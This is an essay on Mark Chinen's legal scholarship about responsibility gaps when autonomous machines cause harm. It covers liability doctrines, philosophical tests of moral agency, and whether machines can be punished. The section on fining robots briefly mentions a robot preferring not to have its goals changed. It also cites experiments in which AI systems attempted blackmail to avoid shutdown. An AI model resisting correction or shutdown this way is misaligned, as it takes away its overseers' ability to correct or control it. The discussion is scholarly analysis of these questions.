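# Mark Chinen on whether autonomous machines could themselves bear legal responsibility

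## Why Mark Chinen asks whether machines could be responsible

Mark Chinen is a professor at Seattle University School of Law who writes on international law, theology and the legal treatment of artificial intelligence. He studied at Yale Divinity School and then Harvard Law School, and practised trade, banking and securities law in Washington before teaching. His main contribution to the debate about machines and responsibility is a long article, *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (2016), which grew into a book, *Law and Autonomous Machines* (2019). His next book was about the international governance of AI. In a 2024 podcast, Frazier, Chinen and Patja's *Mark Chinen on International Human Rights Law as a Framework for AI*, he argued that human rights should supply the overarching values from which more specific AI rules derive.

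In his 2016 article, Chinen asks what happens to legal responsibility as machines decide more for themselves. In this debate, an autonomous machine is a machine or software system that to some degree chooses its own actions, without a human deciding each one. When such a machine hurts someone, a court looks for a person or company to hold responsible. If no human can fairly be held responsible, there is a responsibility gap. The machine cannot fill that gap under present law. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), AI remains property and has no duties, so it incurs no direct liability. Chinen started from the philosopher Peter Asaro's call for theories of punishment, agency and responsibility that fit large systems of humans and machines working together. Chinen observes that most existing theories start from one human being who did one thing.

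### Closeness to humans and degree of autonomy

Chinen considers two parameters, the nexus between the machine and human activity, meaning how closely its behaviour connects to what particular people want and do, and the machine's degree of autonomy in making decisions. Responsibility is easy to assign when a man damages his neighbour's bushes with pruning shears, because shears don't make decisions. It can also be assigned when a sophisticated machine plainly carries out its owner's will, because the machine's behaviour is still closely connected to a human. It becomes difficult to assign when the machine's own decisions explain the harm better than anyone's instructions do.

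Chinen's argument that machine autonomy weakens the case for holding humans responsible rests on a view of blame he finds in otherwise rival moral theories. From Aristotle onward, philosophers have tied blame to acts that a person chose freely and with some knowledge of the consequences. Gary Watson, a philosopher of responsibility, adds that connecting an act to a person is not enough to make it fair to sanction her for it. She must also have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanction. Someone who can neither foresee nor control what a machine will do has no such opportunity.

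Chinen also makes an argument about incentives. Sanctions are supposed to make people careful, but people who cannot supervise a machine have little to be careful about, and someone who expects to pay regardless of what she does has less reason to take care. He notes the economists' reply that a manufacturer who must always pay will raise its prices, and buyers will then move towards safer products. This reply works well for manufacturers but much less well for soldiers or passengers, because they have no prices to raise.

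Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was at fault, already departs from the idea that responsibility depends on individual fault. Chinen counts it as a form of associational responsibility, his term for holding someone responsible for what another did because of a link between them. He argues that as machines become more autonomous, societies must either accept more responsibility by association or let manufacturers, owners and users escape legal responsibility.

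### Old law for new machines

Lawyers start such a choice with existing law. J. M. Balkin, a law professor, argued in *Cultural Software* (1998) that law, ethics and technology resemble tools. People apply the tools they already have to new situations, run into unforeseen consequences, and then alter the tools to suit the situation their use has created. Balkin called this habit bricolage, or making do with what is at hand, a term he took from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Chinen used the same term in an interview with AI and Faith, *On Autonomous Vehicles, AI Bias, and Law*, from about 2022.

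The example of bricolage in the interview is the law of animals. Chinen said that while a company controls its AI system, it is fairly easy to trace responsibility to the company. A system that has slipped beyond its owner's control is more like a wild animal, and the law may then hold the owner strictly liable simply for owning it. The analogy gives the victim somebody to sue, but the result may not be fair. The buyer of a software service may not have chosen to keep something that everyone knows to be dangerous, as the keeper of a tiger has.

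In the 2016 article, Chinen applies existing legal doctrines to three cases. The first is a self-driving car that hits a person, a pressing example because what he counts as the first death in a self-driving vehicle had occurred that year, on May 7. Driver error is largely removed as a cause, so claims shift to the manufacturer under product liability, the law of defective goods. American courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect or, on a newer test, whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) is one of Chinen's main sources, doubt that victims of faulty software could often prove that a better design existed. A user who configured the system may also have broken the chain of causation between the manufacturer and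 the harm.

A lawyer could instead treat the car as a chauffeur. Under agency law, the car would be the owner's agent, and the owner, as principal, would be responsible for what it did within the scope of its task. If the car went off on an excursion of its own, which lawyers call a "frolic and detour", the claim would again be against the manufacturer, for building a car capable of it.

Agency law is also the usual way to analyze a program that makes a contract its owner never approved. The owner of a shopping website has no intention about any particular sale and knows only the rules that the program applies. Chopra and White turn to apparent authority, under which a principal is bound if the other party reasonably believes that the agent may act and can trace that belief to something the principal did. A customer who accepts an absurdly low price fails this test because it is not reasonable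 to believe that the program may offer it. However, a program does not formally qualify as an agent under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which requires an agent to be a person able to hold rights and duties. Ugo Pagallo, another legal scholar, accepts agency law for ordinary electronic contracts but thinks it works badly for an automated trading system that causes a massive loss.

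The hardest case is an autonomous weapon that fails to tell civilians from soldiers. An officer who orders a machine to commit a war crime is guilty of that crime, but one whose machine picks the wrong target unprompted may lack the *mens rea*, or guilty mind, that the crime requires. The commanding officer is even further removed from the act. International law can still attribute the weapon's act to the state that deployed it, under the rules of state responsibility.

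So courts can usually hold somebody responsible under existing doctrine, but each case raises a different difficulty. For the car it is proving a defect, for the contract it is the legal status of the program, and for the weapon it is the guilty mind. Only the last is plainly a problem about blame. A legislature could ease the other two by changing a burden of proof or a definition.

### The responsibility gap in Sparrow and Matthias

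The strongest statement of the gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Chinen at one point misnames "Peter". In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued roughly as follows:

1. To call an agent autonomous is to say that its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends.
2. If an agent's actions are its own in this sense, nobody else is responsible for them.
3. So anyone who blames the programmer or the commander must deny that the machine was autonomous in what it did.

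Sparrow does not say that machines have reached this condition, or that they will. He claims that the more autonomous real machines are, the less it seems that those who design them or order them into action should answer for the results. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Andreas Matthias made a similar argument, based on control, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that there is a growing class of machines that learn in operation, and that nobody has enough control over their actions to take responsibility for them.

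Step 2 is doubtful as a description of law, because employers are routinely liable for the negligence of their employees, who are fully autonomous. Chinen's framework can account for this example, because the employer's liability is itself associational and needs a justification other than the employer's fault. If Sparrow and Matthias are right, one kind of ground for holding humans responsible disappears, but other grounds may remain.

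Chinen also declines to apply Sparrow's conclusion directly to law. Where the law permits whatever it does not forbid, a machine is not illegal to build or use just because no programmer is responsible for it. This makes the problem worse, because machines could operate lawfully and injure people with nobody liable. Consumers and civilians would bear the losses, and manufacturers would have less reason to avoid unreasonable risks.

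Some scholars don't share the worry about a gap in responsibility. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that states can secure compliance with the laws of war in ways other than prosecuting individuals, and that the threat of prosecution could discourage weapons that would spare civilians. Christopher Toscano expects humans to stay involved in the use of autonomous weapons in the near term, and points out that the machines constantly record data, which would help investigators. These arguments address how much a gap would matter in practice, but they don't show that an officer could fairly be blamed for a choice the machine made.

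### Spreading liability among humans

If no single human is at fault, perhaps many humans can share the burden. David Vladek, in *Machines without Principals* (2014), would make the manufacturer of a self-driving car strictly liable. Because he concedes that this can be unfair to the manufacturer, he would let it recover contributions from suppliers and programmers through common-enterprise liability, which binds parties who pursued a common aim without determining what each one did. Chinen objects that this remedies one doubtful association with a wider one. A further difficulty is that the wrongdoing that justified joint liability in the original cases may be missing from the new ones. Vladek describes the existing doctrine as covering parties who "engaged in wrongdoing" together, but he wants to extend it to cases in which nobody can assign fault to a specific person.

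In 2010, a group of scholars tried to keep responsibility tied to individual conduct. Rule 2 of their five rules on moral responsibility for computing artifacts holds that a person's share of responsibility does not shrink because more people join the project, and that each person answers for the artifact's effects so far as he or she could reasonably foresee them. This limit is sensible, but it may excuse nearly everyone. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe computers built by hundreds of engineers, with components from separate companies, so that no person or group may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. Chinen adds that many things are foreseeable in some sense, and that calling a risk foreseeable is often a way of deciding who should bear it.

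Chinen then turns to the philosophical literature on groups, reasoning that a human and a machine who cause harm together raise the same questions as a group of two. He cares most about when responsibility passes from a group to its members. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that judgments about members do not follow from judgments about the collective, so something about the member has to justify the transfer, and there are two main candidates for what that is.

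One possible reason to hold members of a group responsible for each other's acts is that they share a goal. Conspirators who share the aim of committing a crime can fairly share the guilt, but the engineer, programmer and manufacturer of an autonomous car share the aim of making a car, which is not wrong. Soldiers on a mission also share an objective, yet the law does not impute one soldier's war crime to the rest. The legal scholar Ian Lee tries to improve on this with the idea of a team, whose members see themselves as members and answer for one another because each has contributed to the team's goals. Chinen replies that people will always be able to dispute whether a supply chain held together by contracts has enough common ethos to count as a team.

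The other possible basis for responsibility is shared benefit, the idea that whoever profits from the machine should help pay for its accidents. Mark Reiff objects that members of a group do not benefit equally, and that receiving a benefit is a different wrong from the original one. Richard Vernon worries that the burden of a sanction may far exceed the benefit, and notes that some people, such as a state's most vulnerable citizens, rightly receive benefits without being expected to give anything back.

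These objections are stronger against punishment than against compensation. Avia Pasternak makes this distinction in writing about collective wrongdoing. Punishment expresses condemnation, so it requires personal fault, while liability only covers the costs of a wrong, so a group's members may share it without fault. Chinen answers that a member who pays without being culpable still bears liability by association. That is true, but it does not show that the payment is unjust. A car manufacturer profits from the car, can test and redesign it, and can pass the cost of accidents on to its customers. Together, those facts make a respectable case for making the company pay for accidents, though none of them would justify calling its engineers criminals.

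Chinen also considers more radical revisions, including no-fault insurance and F. Allan Hanson's proposal to treat human and machine as one extended agent. He expects such changes only at the margins, because the idea of individual responsibility is so deeply held, and he concludes that the gap is likely to persist.

Chinen himself narrows that conclusion a good deal. Wallach had used the investigation of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster to show how hard it is to say who or what is to blame when a complex system fails. Chinen adds that the problems of associational responsibility become pressing only if society wants to look beyond the corporations that built the shuttle and blame individual engineers, designers and the officials who ordered the launch. If society is content to hold the corporation responsible, existing law can already do so, with or without autonomous machines.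 The machines would matter only if they were too sophisticated for anyone to attribute their decisions to colleagues, supervisors or designers, but not autonomous enough to take the blame themselves.

The qualification narrows the gap more for car accidents than for war crimes. A person hit by a car may be satisfied with a judgment against the manufacturer, but war crimes prosecutions exist to hold individuals responsible, so a finding against the state does not replace them.

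### AI agents as a test of the premise

Chinen wrote before companies sold AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks for a user with little supervision. These agents are closer to the autonomous machines he described than most machines of 2016 were, and legal scholars disagree about whether they weaken the link between a machine's actions and human responsibility.

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an AI agent is a tool. They apply agency law to it only by analogy, because software cannot consent to a relationship with a principal and penalties do not discipline it as they discipline a person. They want to keep the companies behind the agents responsible, and warn that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will use that independence to limit their own liability. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly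 told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) called the submission "remarkable", as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts, and held the airline responsible.

The case shows where courts start, but it is a weak test of Chinen's premise because a chatbot that answers customers on an airline's own website is closely tied to the company and decides little. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) offers a harder example, a founder who staffs a whole company with AI agents. It lists the difficulty of holding that founder vicariously liable (liable for the acts of another) among the open questions.

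Desai and Riedl also argue on technical grounds that an agent's actions tend to be traceable to somebody. An agent that buys something or places a call usually works through an API, an interface by which one program requests services from another, and the services behind these interfaces commonly require an account, credentials or a means of payment. This is a reason to think that the nexus can stay firm as autonomy rises. But tracing an action to a person does not show that the person could have prevented the harm, and on that point Desai and Riedl concede much of what Chinen assumes. They write that the more a program can learn and the more changeable its surroundings, the less completely anyone can specify what it should do, and that nobody can tell how a language model will behave by inspecting its parameters.

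Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls AI agents actors rather than mere tools. He uses agency law to identify the problems they raise, without claiming that it applies to them directly. He argues that its usual remedies may fail with agents that work at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret, so lawmakers need rules allocating liability among the people who design, operate and use them. The *Restatement* calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present", and Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger with a system's autonomy. He also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's reply that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law stops helping just when autonomy causes the most trouble. Chinen raises the same problem when he discusses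 frolic and detour, but Chesterman makes it an objection to the whole approach.

Both positions leave room to hold the company that built the agent liable. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) argues that developers exert a persistent, extensive and partly hidden influence over an agent even while it is ostensibly acting for its user, and that current agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with such a party. Chinen made a similar point in the 2024 podcast with Frazier and colleagues, where he remarked that technology firms would keep control over their software after they released it.

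If that is right, his two parameters can vary independently. An agent may grow more autonomous from its user's point of view while its developer stays close to it. Watson's principle of fairness requires an opportunity to prevent harm, and the developer may then have one even where the user does not. However, Lee describes the developer's influence as incomplete, so some harmful acts may still be beyond anyone's control. She would adapt agency law to reach developers rather than abandon it.

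## Whether a machine could be a moral agent

If neither the user nor the developer could have prevented a harm, only the machine is left to blame. It would have to be a moral agent, a being that people can rightly praise or blame for what it does. Chinen surveys philosophers' accounts of human responsibility and mostly uses them to ask when humans should answer for machines. They also imply conditions that a machine would have to meet before anyone could blame it.

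### What the philosophical tests require

Aristotle reserved praise and blame for voluntary actions. An action is involuntary if its cause lies outside the agent, as when the wind carries someone off, or if the agent acts in ignorance. Praise also requires rational choice, in which the agent deliberates and then chooses an action as a means to an end. A program that gathers facts and compares plans does something like this. It is harder to show that the action originates in the machine and not in the people who built it.

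The British philosopher Peter Strawson focused on the practice of blaming rather than the nature of the agent. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he observed that people demand some goodwill from those they deal with, and feel gratitude or resentment depending on whether they get it. They suspend these reactive attitudes when someone has an excuse or is incapable of ordinary relationships. Because resentment is neither true nor false, a community need not settle whether the will is free before it blames anyone. Chinen infers that communities could choose to consider new forms of responsibility to accommodate machines.

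On Strawson's account, a machine could be a moral agent only if people could sensibly demand goodwill from it. He exempts from blame beings that cannot take part in relationships involving that demand. He also warned against treating praise and blame merely as ways to regulate behaviour, because they express attitudes that people really have. People may one day sincerely resent machines, but a legislature cannot create that resentment just because it would be convenient.

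Gary Watson, whose principle of fairness supports Chinen's worry about blaming humans, distinguished being responsible from being held responsible. A person is responsible for an act that reveals her commitments, so that others can judge her as someone who adopted certain ends. Holding her responsible also involves making demands on her and imposing sanctions. A machine might be responsible if its behaviour expressed ends that it had in some sense adopted. To be held responsible, it would also need a reasonable opportunity to avoid the sanction, and presumably the sanction would have to make some difference to it.

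For the philosopher Marina Oshana, a person is responsible for an act if it is fitting that she give an account of it. She must be rational, self-aware, and able to appreciate and answer telling questions. Current language models produce explanations on request, so they appear closer to passing this test than the machines of 2016 did. But an explanation is an account only if it reports why the act happened and the speaker understands the question as a moral challenge. Fluent text doesn't establish either condition. The opacity of a neural network should not count too heavily against it, however, because people also have to infer each other's knowledge and intentions from behaviour, as Matthias points out in *The responsibility gap*.

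### Hew's argument that artificial moral agents are infeasible

Aristotle's requirement that the source of an action lie in the agent is the basis of the most direct argument against machine agency that Chinen considers. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, looks for a condition that every moral agent must satisfy, without claiming to know what would be sufficient. He argues as follows:

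1. Engineers call anything an intelligent agent if it gets from sensing to acting without human intervention. A thermostat qualifies, and so does a mousetrap.
2. A mousetrap deserves no praise or blame, because humans supplied all the rules it follows.
3. For any system S, find whatever supplied its rules (S′), then whatever supplied the rules of S′ (S″), and so on. If every such chain reaches, after finitely many steps, a human who is outside the systems in it, then S is not a moral agent. The humans whom the chains reach hold the responsibility.
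4. All foreseeable technologies fail this test, because each has some part that a human fixed.
5. So artificial agents will bear no responsibility for the foreseeable future, and humans will bear all of it.

Hew supports step 4 by going through seven kinds of technology. A learning system changes how it turns inputs into outputs, but the program that makes the changes stays as its programmer wrote it. An evolutionary program breeds and selects candidate solutions by rules that a programmer specified.

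Even if machines build other machines for many generations before the last one builds a mousetrap, the product is still a mousetrap and the people who started the process are still responsible for it. But a system would escape the criterion if it could rewrite the systems that supply its own rules until nobody could attribute those rules to a human. Hew considers this beyond foreseeable technology but does not call it impossible. He thinks an adult in her right mind escapes the criterion because she helps supply her own rules.

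That treatment of the adult is the weakest part of the argument, because Hew proposes it without arguing for it. He says that a learning machine revises its values with capacities it was given, but a critic could say the same of a person, whose capacities come from her genes and upbringing. Chinen likens the argument to the old debate about determinism and calls it, in a sense, unanswerable. Still, it is unclear why a rule from a programmer should exclude agency when a disposition from evolution does not. Perhaps the reason is that a programmer, unlike evolution, can be blamed. But then the criterion helps identify responsible humans without settling whether the machine is a moral agent.

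### Hew's condition and trained models

Hew writes that neural networks, in which simple units affect each other through weighted connections, "may offer a path" to a system that supplies its own rules. He adds that the system no longer qualifies if training applied by humans determines the weights. Chinen overstates this concession when he says Hew accepts that neural networks have enough autonomy to qualify for praise or blame.

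Read literally, this condition excludes current language models. Their developers choose the design of the network, the training data and the objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights. No person picks the individual weights, but Hew would still hold the developers responsible, because he thinks that someone who activates a machine without being able to predict what it will build is responsible for whatever it builds. Having a model help to train its successor would not change this, since responsibility would still trace back to the people who trained the first model.

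Hew's procedure depends heavily on what it means to supply a rule. A programmer who writes a rule knows what it is, but a developer who trains a network causes it to follow rules that nobody has read and that, as Desai and Riedl concede, nobody can work out from its parameters. Language models also learn from text by a vast number of writers. Those writers are external humans who helped to supply the rules, so Hew's procedure seems to make them responsible too, which is absurd. He leaves it to others to divide responsibility among the humans, which is a small omission for a mousetrap but leaves most of the problem unsolved for a trained model.

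### The Mars rover and the electronic trustee

Chinen uses two examples to challenge Hew. The first comes from Matthias, who imagines a Mars rover that learns as it drives. After crossing a stretch of ground, the rover stores a video image of it and an estimate of how easy it was to cross. When it comes to similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. One day it falls into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the rover relied on facts it learned only after landing.

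Matthias concludes that such behaviour "must be attributed to the machine itself". The rover example may show that the humans are not to blame, but it gives no reason to blame the rover, even though his wording suggests that the machine is responsible. He says that the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship between humans and machines. He also begins with a simpler vehicle that a technician steers from Earth through a sandstorm and loses through no one's fault. In such cases, he writes, society ascribes no responsibility and bears the cost collectively. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* also presents him as denying that anyone can answer for such accidents.

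Hew disputes even the claim about the humans. He accepts that a machine may be unpredictable, but assigns responsibility to the people who chose to build or use it. This is persuasive for a manufacturer that could have sold something safer, but less so for another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A rural clinic may have no better way to get a diagnosis, so it is hardly at fault for using the program.

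The other example is an electronic trustee, a program that manages property for someone else's benefit. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, considers the objection that a program would have to refer discretionary decisions to a human, who would therefore be the real trustee. He replies that a program administering many thousands of trusts might need the human in only a few cases, or in none. He thinks it would be strange to call an unidentified person the real trustee of all the other trusts when that person had no contact with them, and more natural to say that the program was the trustee until a human took over. Chinen supposes that the program, after handling thousands of trusts without mishap, makes one mistake that would count as malpractice. He finds it somewhat strained to hold the human trustee responsible for that mistake.

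This is a good argument about who did the work but a weak one about blame, because a good record does not make a device a moral agent. A lift may make thousands of safe trips, but when it falls people still ask about its manufacturer and its maintenance. The example also does not rule out the people Hew would mainly hold responsible, since he would look to the trustee's designers as well as to the human on standby. Solum himself asked whether a program could become a legal person, which need not depend on whether it deserves blame.

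Both examples are persuasive partly because the word "autonomy" is ambiguous. Hew notes that engineers apply it to a machine that acts without human intervention, while moral philosophers, especially followers of Kant, mean the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Chia, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI*, likewise propose that Person Autonomy and Machine Autonomy are separate concepts and that the law should distinguish them. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, start from a definition in American defence studies, in which autonomy results from delegating a decision to an entity that is allowed to act within set boundaries. A machine can gain much of this delegated autonomy without adopting ends of its own, whereas Sparrow's argument was about agents whose actions reflect their own ends. Machines that make more decisions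 without supervision are therefore not necessarily getting closer to the condition he described.

### Human and machine as one agent

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the skin bag*, avoids choosing between human and machine by proposing an extended agent that includes everything needed for the act. He reasons that responsibility for an act lies with whatever carried it out, and many acts need both people and technology. He agrees that the humans involved must be free and aware of the consequences, but argues that there must also be an action, which the humans often could not have performed without the other parts. He thinks this explains why a driver has more responsibilities than a cyclist, and why a president who can launch nuclear weapons has far more than either.

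A simpler explanation for the last point is that a person with more powerful tools can do more harm and so has more to be careful about, which leaves the responsibility with the person. The philosopher Ronald Giere disputes the inference itself in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*. Hanson had argued in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* that moral responsibility is a kind of causal responsibility. Giere replies that an object can be causally necessary to an outcome without being morally responsible for it, even if we judge acts by their consequences.

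Chinen is more sympathetic, and thinks that people who depend heavily on machines might come to feel it is fair to answer for what a machine does. His main objection uses Watson's distinction. He can accept that he and a machine together caused a harm, and in that sense were responsible for it. But once someone holds the pair responsible, only the human feels the consequences, perhaps for something he could neither foresee nor control. The proposal therefore brings back the unfairness of responsibility by association. Chinen also asks how close the tie must be, since a person joins and leaves many such pairs in a day. If the pair that caused a serious harm existed for only a few minutes, people will be tempted to return to judging the human alone.

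### Building machines that behave morally

Engineers can try to make machines behave well without settling whether the machines are moral agents. The simplest way is to program them to follow existing law, so that cars obey traffic rules and weapons obey the laws of war. In a 2008 report on military robots, Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney argued that this will not be enough, because weapons will become more autonomous, they will meet conditions that their designers did not anticipate, and their complexity will make their responses hard to predict. Chinen adds that law cannot always be reduced to rules of decision, and that many legal questions arise only after the event. A court, for instance, decides whether a driver took reasonable care by looking back at the circumstances.

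Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen recommend combining top-down and bottom-up approaches. Designers would give the machine general principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These apply to many situations but are too vague to settle what to do in each, so the machine's rules of behaviour would also evolve as it learned from particular cases. Wallach and Allen think the combination comes close to instilling a kind of virtue, and they compare training neural networks to Aristotle's explanation of how people develop virtues.

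The hybrid has difficulties of its own. Wallach points out that a machine must recognize when a situation is ethically significant, pick out the relevant information, and know when it has considered enough. Abney observes that programmers will also run into unresolved disputes between ethical theories. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot, even in principle, reason morally as humans do. He appeals to Alan Turing's halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But a proof that no general procedure covers every case does not show that a machine must fail in ordinary cases, and people do not need such a procedure to count as moral agents.

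Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now trains them with a document that has something in common with the hybrid. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The explanations are meant for situations that no rule foresees, where rote compliance fails. But Wallach and Allen wanted some of the rules to evolve from the machine's own experience, whereas Anthropic wrote both the rules and the reasons. By Hew's criterion, the document therefore counts against Claude's being a moral agent. It also strengthens the link between the company and the model's behaviour. A model trained on reasons may give better answers to Oshana's telling questions, but those answers would not settle whether it appreciates the reasons.

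Hew says that machines running ethical algorithms written by humans are not moral agents, however well they perform. Chinen nevertheless predicts that success in building such machines will strengthen calls to treat them as moral agents. On Strawson's view, such reactions from people matter a good deal.

### Whom people blame when a machine decides

Chinen cites one study of such reactions, Danielson's *Surprising judgments about robot drivers* (2015). It adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In Danielson's online survey, a robot controlled the train. Only 37% of respondents agreed that the robot should divert it, and slightly more chose a neutral answer. In a 2007 study by John Mikhail, 90% said that a human should divert the trolley.

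These figures do not isolate the effect of the robot, because the samples differ and the human version that Danielson prints asks whether diverting the train is "permissible", which is easier to accept than saying that someone should do it. He admits that his groups were convenient rather than representative, that later respondents could see earlier answers, and that comparisons between surveys are doubtful. Many respondents also rejected the dilemma and wrote that the robot should simply stop the train. People evaded the human version in a similar way. When his research group put it to 73 people, 36 endorsed throwing the switch and shouting a warning to the person on the side track.

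The respondents' written reasons are more informative about blame than the percentages. Many blamed the people on the track for being there, which Danielson did not find in the human version. He then asked 92 students about a driverless car that kills a child who steps out too close for it to stop. He reports that most found some human to blame, although his chart shows only 38 "yes" votes, and the classes disagreed sharply. In one class, all 21 students endorsed an answer that blamed the parents, the child or the car's maker and added that it would be nice if the car could apologize to the family.

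Danielson warns that if autonomous machines come to make life-and-death decisions, the principle that only humans can be responsible may lead people to blame the victims. The principle's supporters hope to prevent such use, but if they fail, denying that a machine is a moral agent will not ensure that the blame falls on someone who could have prevented the harm.

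## Whether punishing or charging a machine would work

Even if no machine is a moral agent, a court could still fine one, switch it off, or order payment from money set aside in its name. Whether that would achieve anything depends on the purpose of the sanction. Chinen lists retribution (giving wrongdoers what they deserve), society's condemnation of the act, deterrence of future wrongs, reform of the offender, and compensation of the victim. Compensation requires only money, while deterrence requires an offender whose behaviour responds to threats. Retribution and condemnation seem to require an offender that cares what happens to it.

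Corporations are said to have no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked, a remark usually attributed to the eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor Edward Thurlow. A company has no conscience and cannot go to prison, and when a court fines it, the loss often passes to its members. Chinen applies the remark to machines because they too are insensitive to condemnation and legal consequences. Punishment may work even less well on machines than on corporations, because an AI system has no people inside it to deter. Low, Wan and Wu point out in *The Future of Machines* that criminal law deters a corporation through its human directors, managers and employees.

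### Fining a robot

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thinks that deterrence can work on a machine that chooses actions by calculating the value of their results. In an example that Chinen retells, a robot values only the money it has and can pick up either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It picks up the $10 bill. But if it expects a $6 fine for doing so, it would gain only $4 from the $10 bill, so it picks up the $5 bill.

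In Hall's example the fine is certain, but real offenders often escape punishment. Suppose instead, in an illustration that is not Hall's, that the robot expects the $6 fine with probability p. The $10 bill is then worth 10 − 6p dollars on average, which is less than $5 only if the chance of a fine is greater than five in six, or about 83%. A larger fine can make up for a smaller chance, but only if the robot can pay it. If the robot owns nothing except the bill, it can lose at most $10, and no fine will deter it when the chance is 50% or less.

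Hall also imagines offering the robot a choice between acting freely and having its goals changed so that it would prefer the $5 bill. The robot chooses to act freely because, under its current goals, it prefers the $10 bill. Chinen presumes the point is that the threat of reprogramming can influence a machine. But the same calculation gives the machine a reason to avoid correction. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

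Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent's goals emerge from training, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. They are answering the objection that fining a robot seems pointless if a programmer can edit its goals and tell it what to do. A sanction that impedes the agent's goals could influence choices that the owner never sees, whether or not the agent is conscious. For this to work, the agent must expect the sanction and pursue its goals steadily enough for the loss to affect its choices.

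*Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, applies the idea to weapons. In its example, a commander orders a machine to clear a house of armed opponents and adds that if any unarmed person dies, the mission will have a 90% chance of counting as a failure. A machine that aims only at success would then kill an unarmed person only if its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10%.

Another order in the paper permits up to three such deaths, which gives the machine a reason not to use up its allowance early. The paper admits a flaw in this order. If the house has four rooms with three civilians in each, a machine that has cleared three rooms without a death no longer has a reason to save its allowance, so it might throw grenades into the last room. These orders are also closer to careful instructions than to legal punishment, because they work only on a machine that already accepts the commander's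 verdict as its goal.

### Confinement, deletion and bans

Asaro replied to Hall that punishment has purposes other than deterring the individual machine, including retribution, reform and the deterrence of others. Chinen collects some alternatives to fines. Pagallo mentions confining a robot to one part of cyberspace or deleting its systems without a backup, and Bernd Carsten Stahl, who writes on computer ethics, mentions banning a system from use. All three stop the machine from repeating the harm, which lawyers call incapacitation, without requiring it to feel or understand anything. Engineers can also reform a machine by retraining it, although *Punishing Robots* concedes that some opaque systems may be impossible to reprogram and would have to be scrapped.

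*Law at the Speed of AI* describes something close to an automatic ban. Each agent would hold a credential tied to an accountable legal person. If the agent became detached from that person, its credential would eventually lapse and every participating service would refuse it. This would protect people only where services check credentials.

All of these sanctions are harder to direct at the right target because programs can be copied. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, asks whether the legal subject would be one running copy of a program or all of them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that punishing a whole model would be disproportionate because it would also punish "innocent" instances. Arbel and colleagues add that sanctioning the wrong AI does not deter the one that did the harm.

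The right target depends on the purpose. If every copy has the same dangerous flaw, it makes sense to withdraw them all, just as a manufacturer recalls every car with faulty brakes, even those that have not crashed. If the aim is to give each copy what it deserves, the innocence of the others matters. Copies might even help with deterrence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that agents could learn from reading about the punishments of earlier agents on the same platform, which would supply some of the wider deterrence that Asaro found missing.

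### Whether punishment requires suffering

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines docking a machine's wages, imprisoning it, damaging it or destroying it. He grants that these measures might satisfy a desire for revenge. But he assumes that, on the most plausible theories, punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. Telling a grieving relative that the machine is "suffering" because nobody has oiled its gears would not be enough. Sparrow adds that a machine has been punished only if people who later learned it was innocent would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

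A machine that met this standard would be what Sparrow calls a full moral person. Sending it to war in place of a human soldier would then have little point, because its destruction would matter as much as the soldier's death. This leads Chinen to ask, without answering, whether it is ethical to design something that can feel anything like pain. If the only reason to do so is to make retribution possible, the answer is probably no. Deterrence and incapacitation do not require the machine to have such feelings, and designers would be creating a being that can be wronged just so that it can be punished.

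The question may also arise sooner than Chinen expected. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that programs trained by reward and penalty already have a very small but nonzero moral importance, because their training resembles how brains learn from reward and punishment. If that is right, ordinary training already raises Chinen's question, though this importance falls far short of what Sparrow requires.

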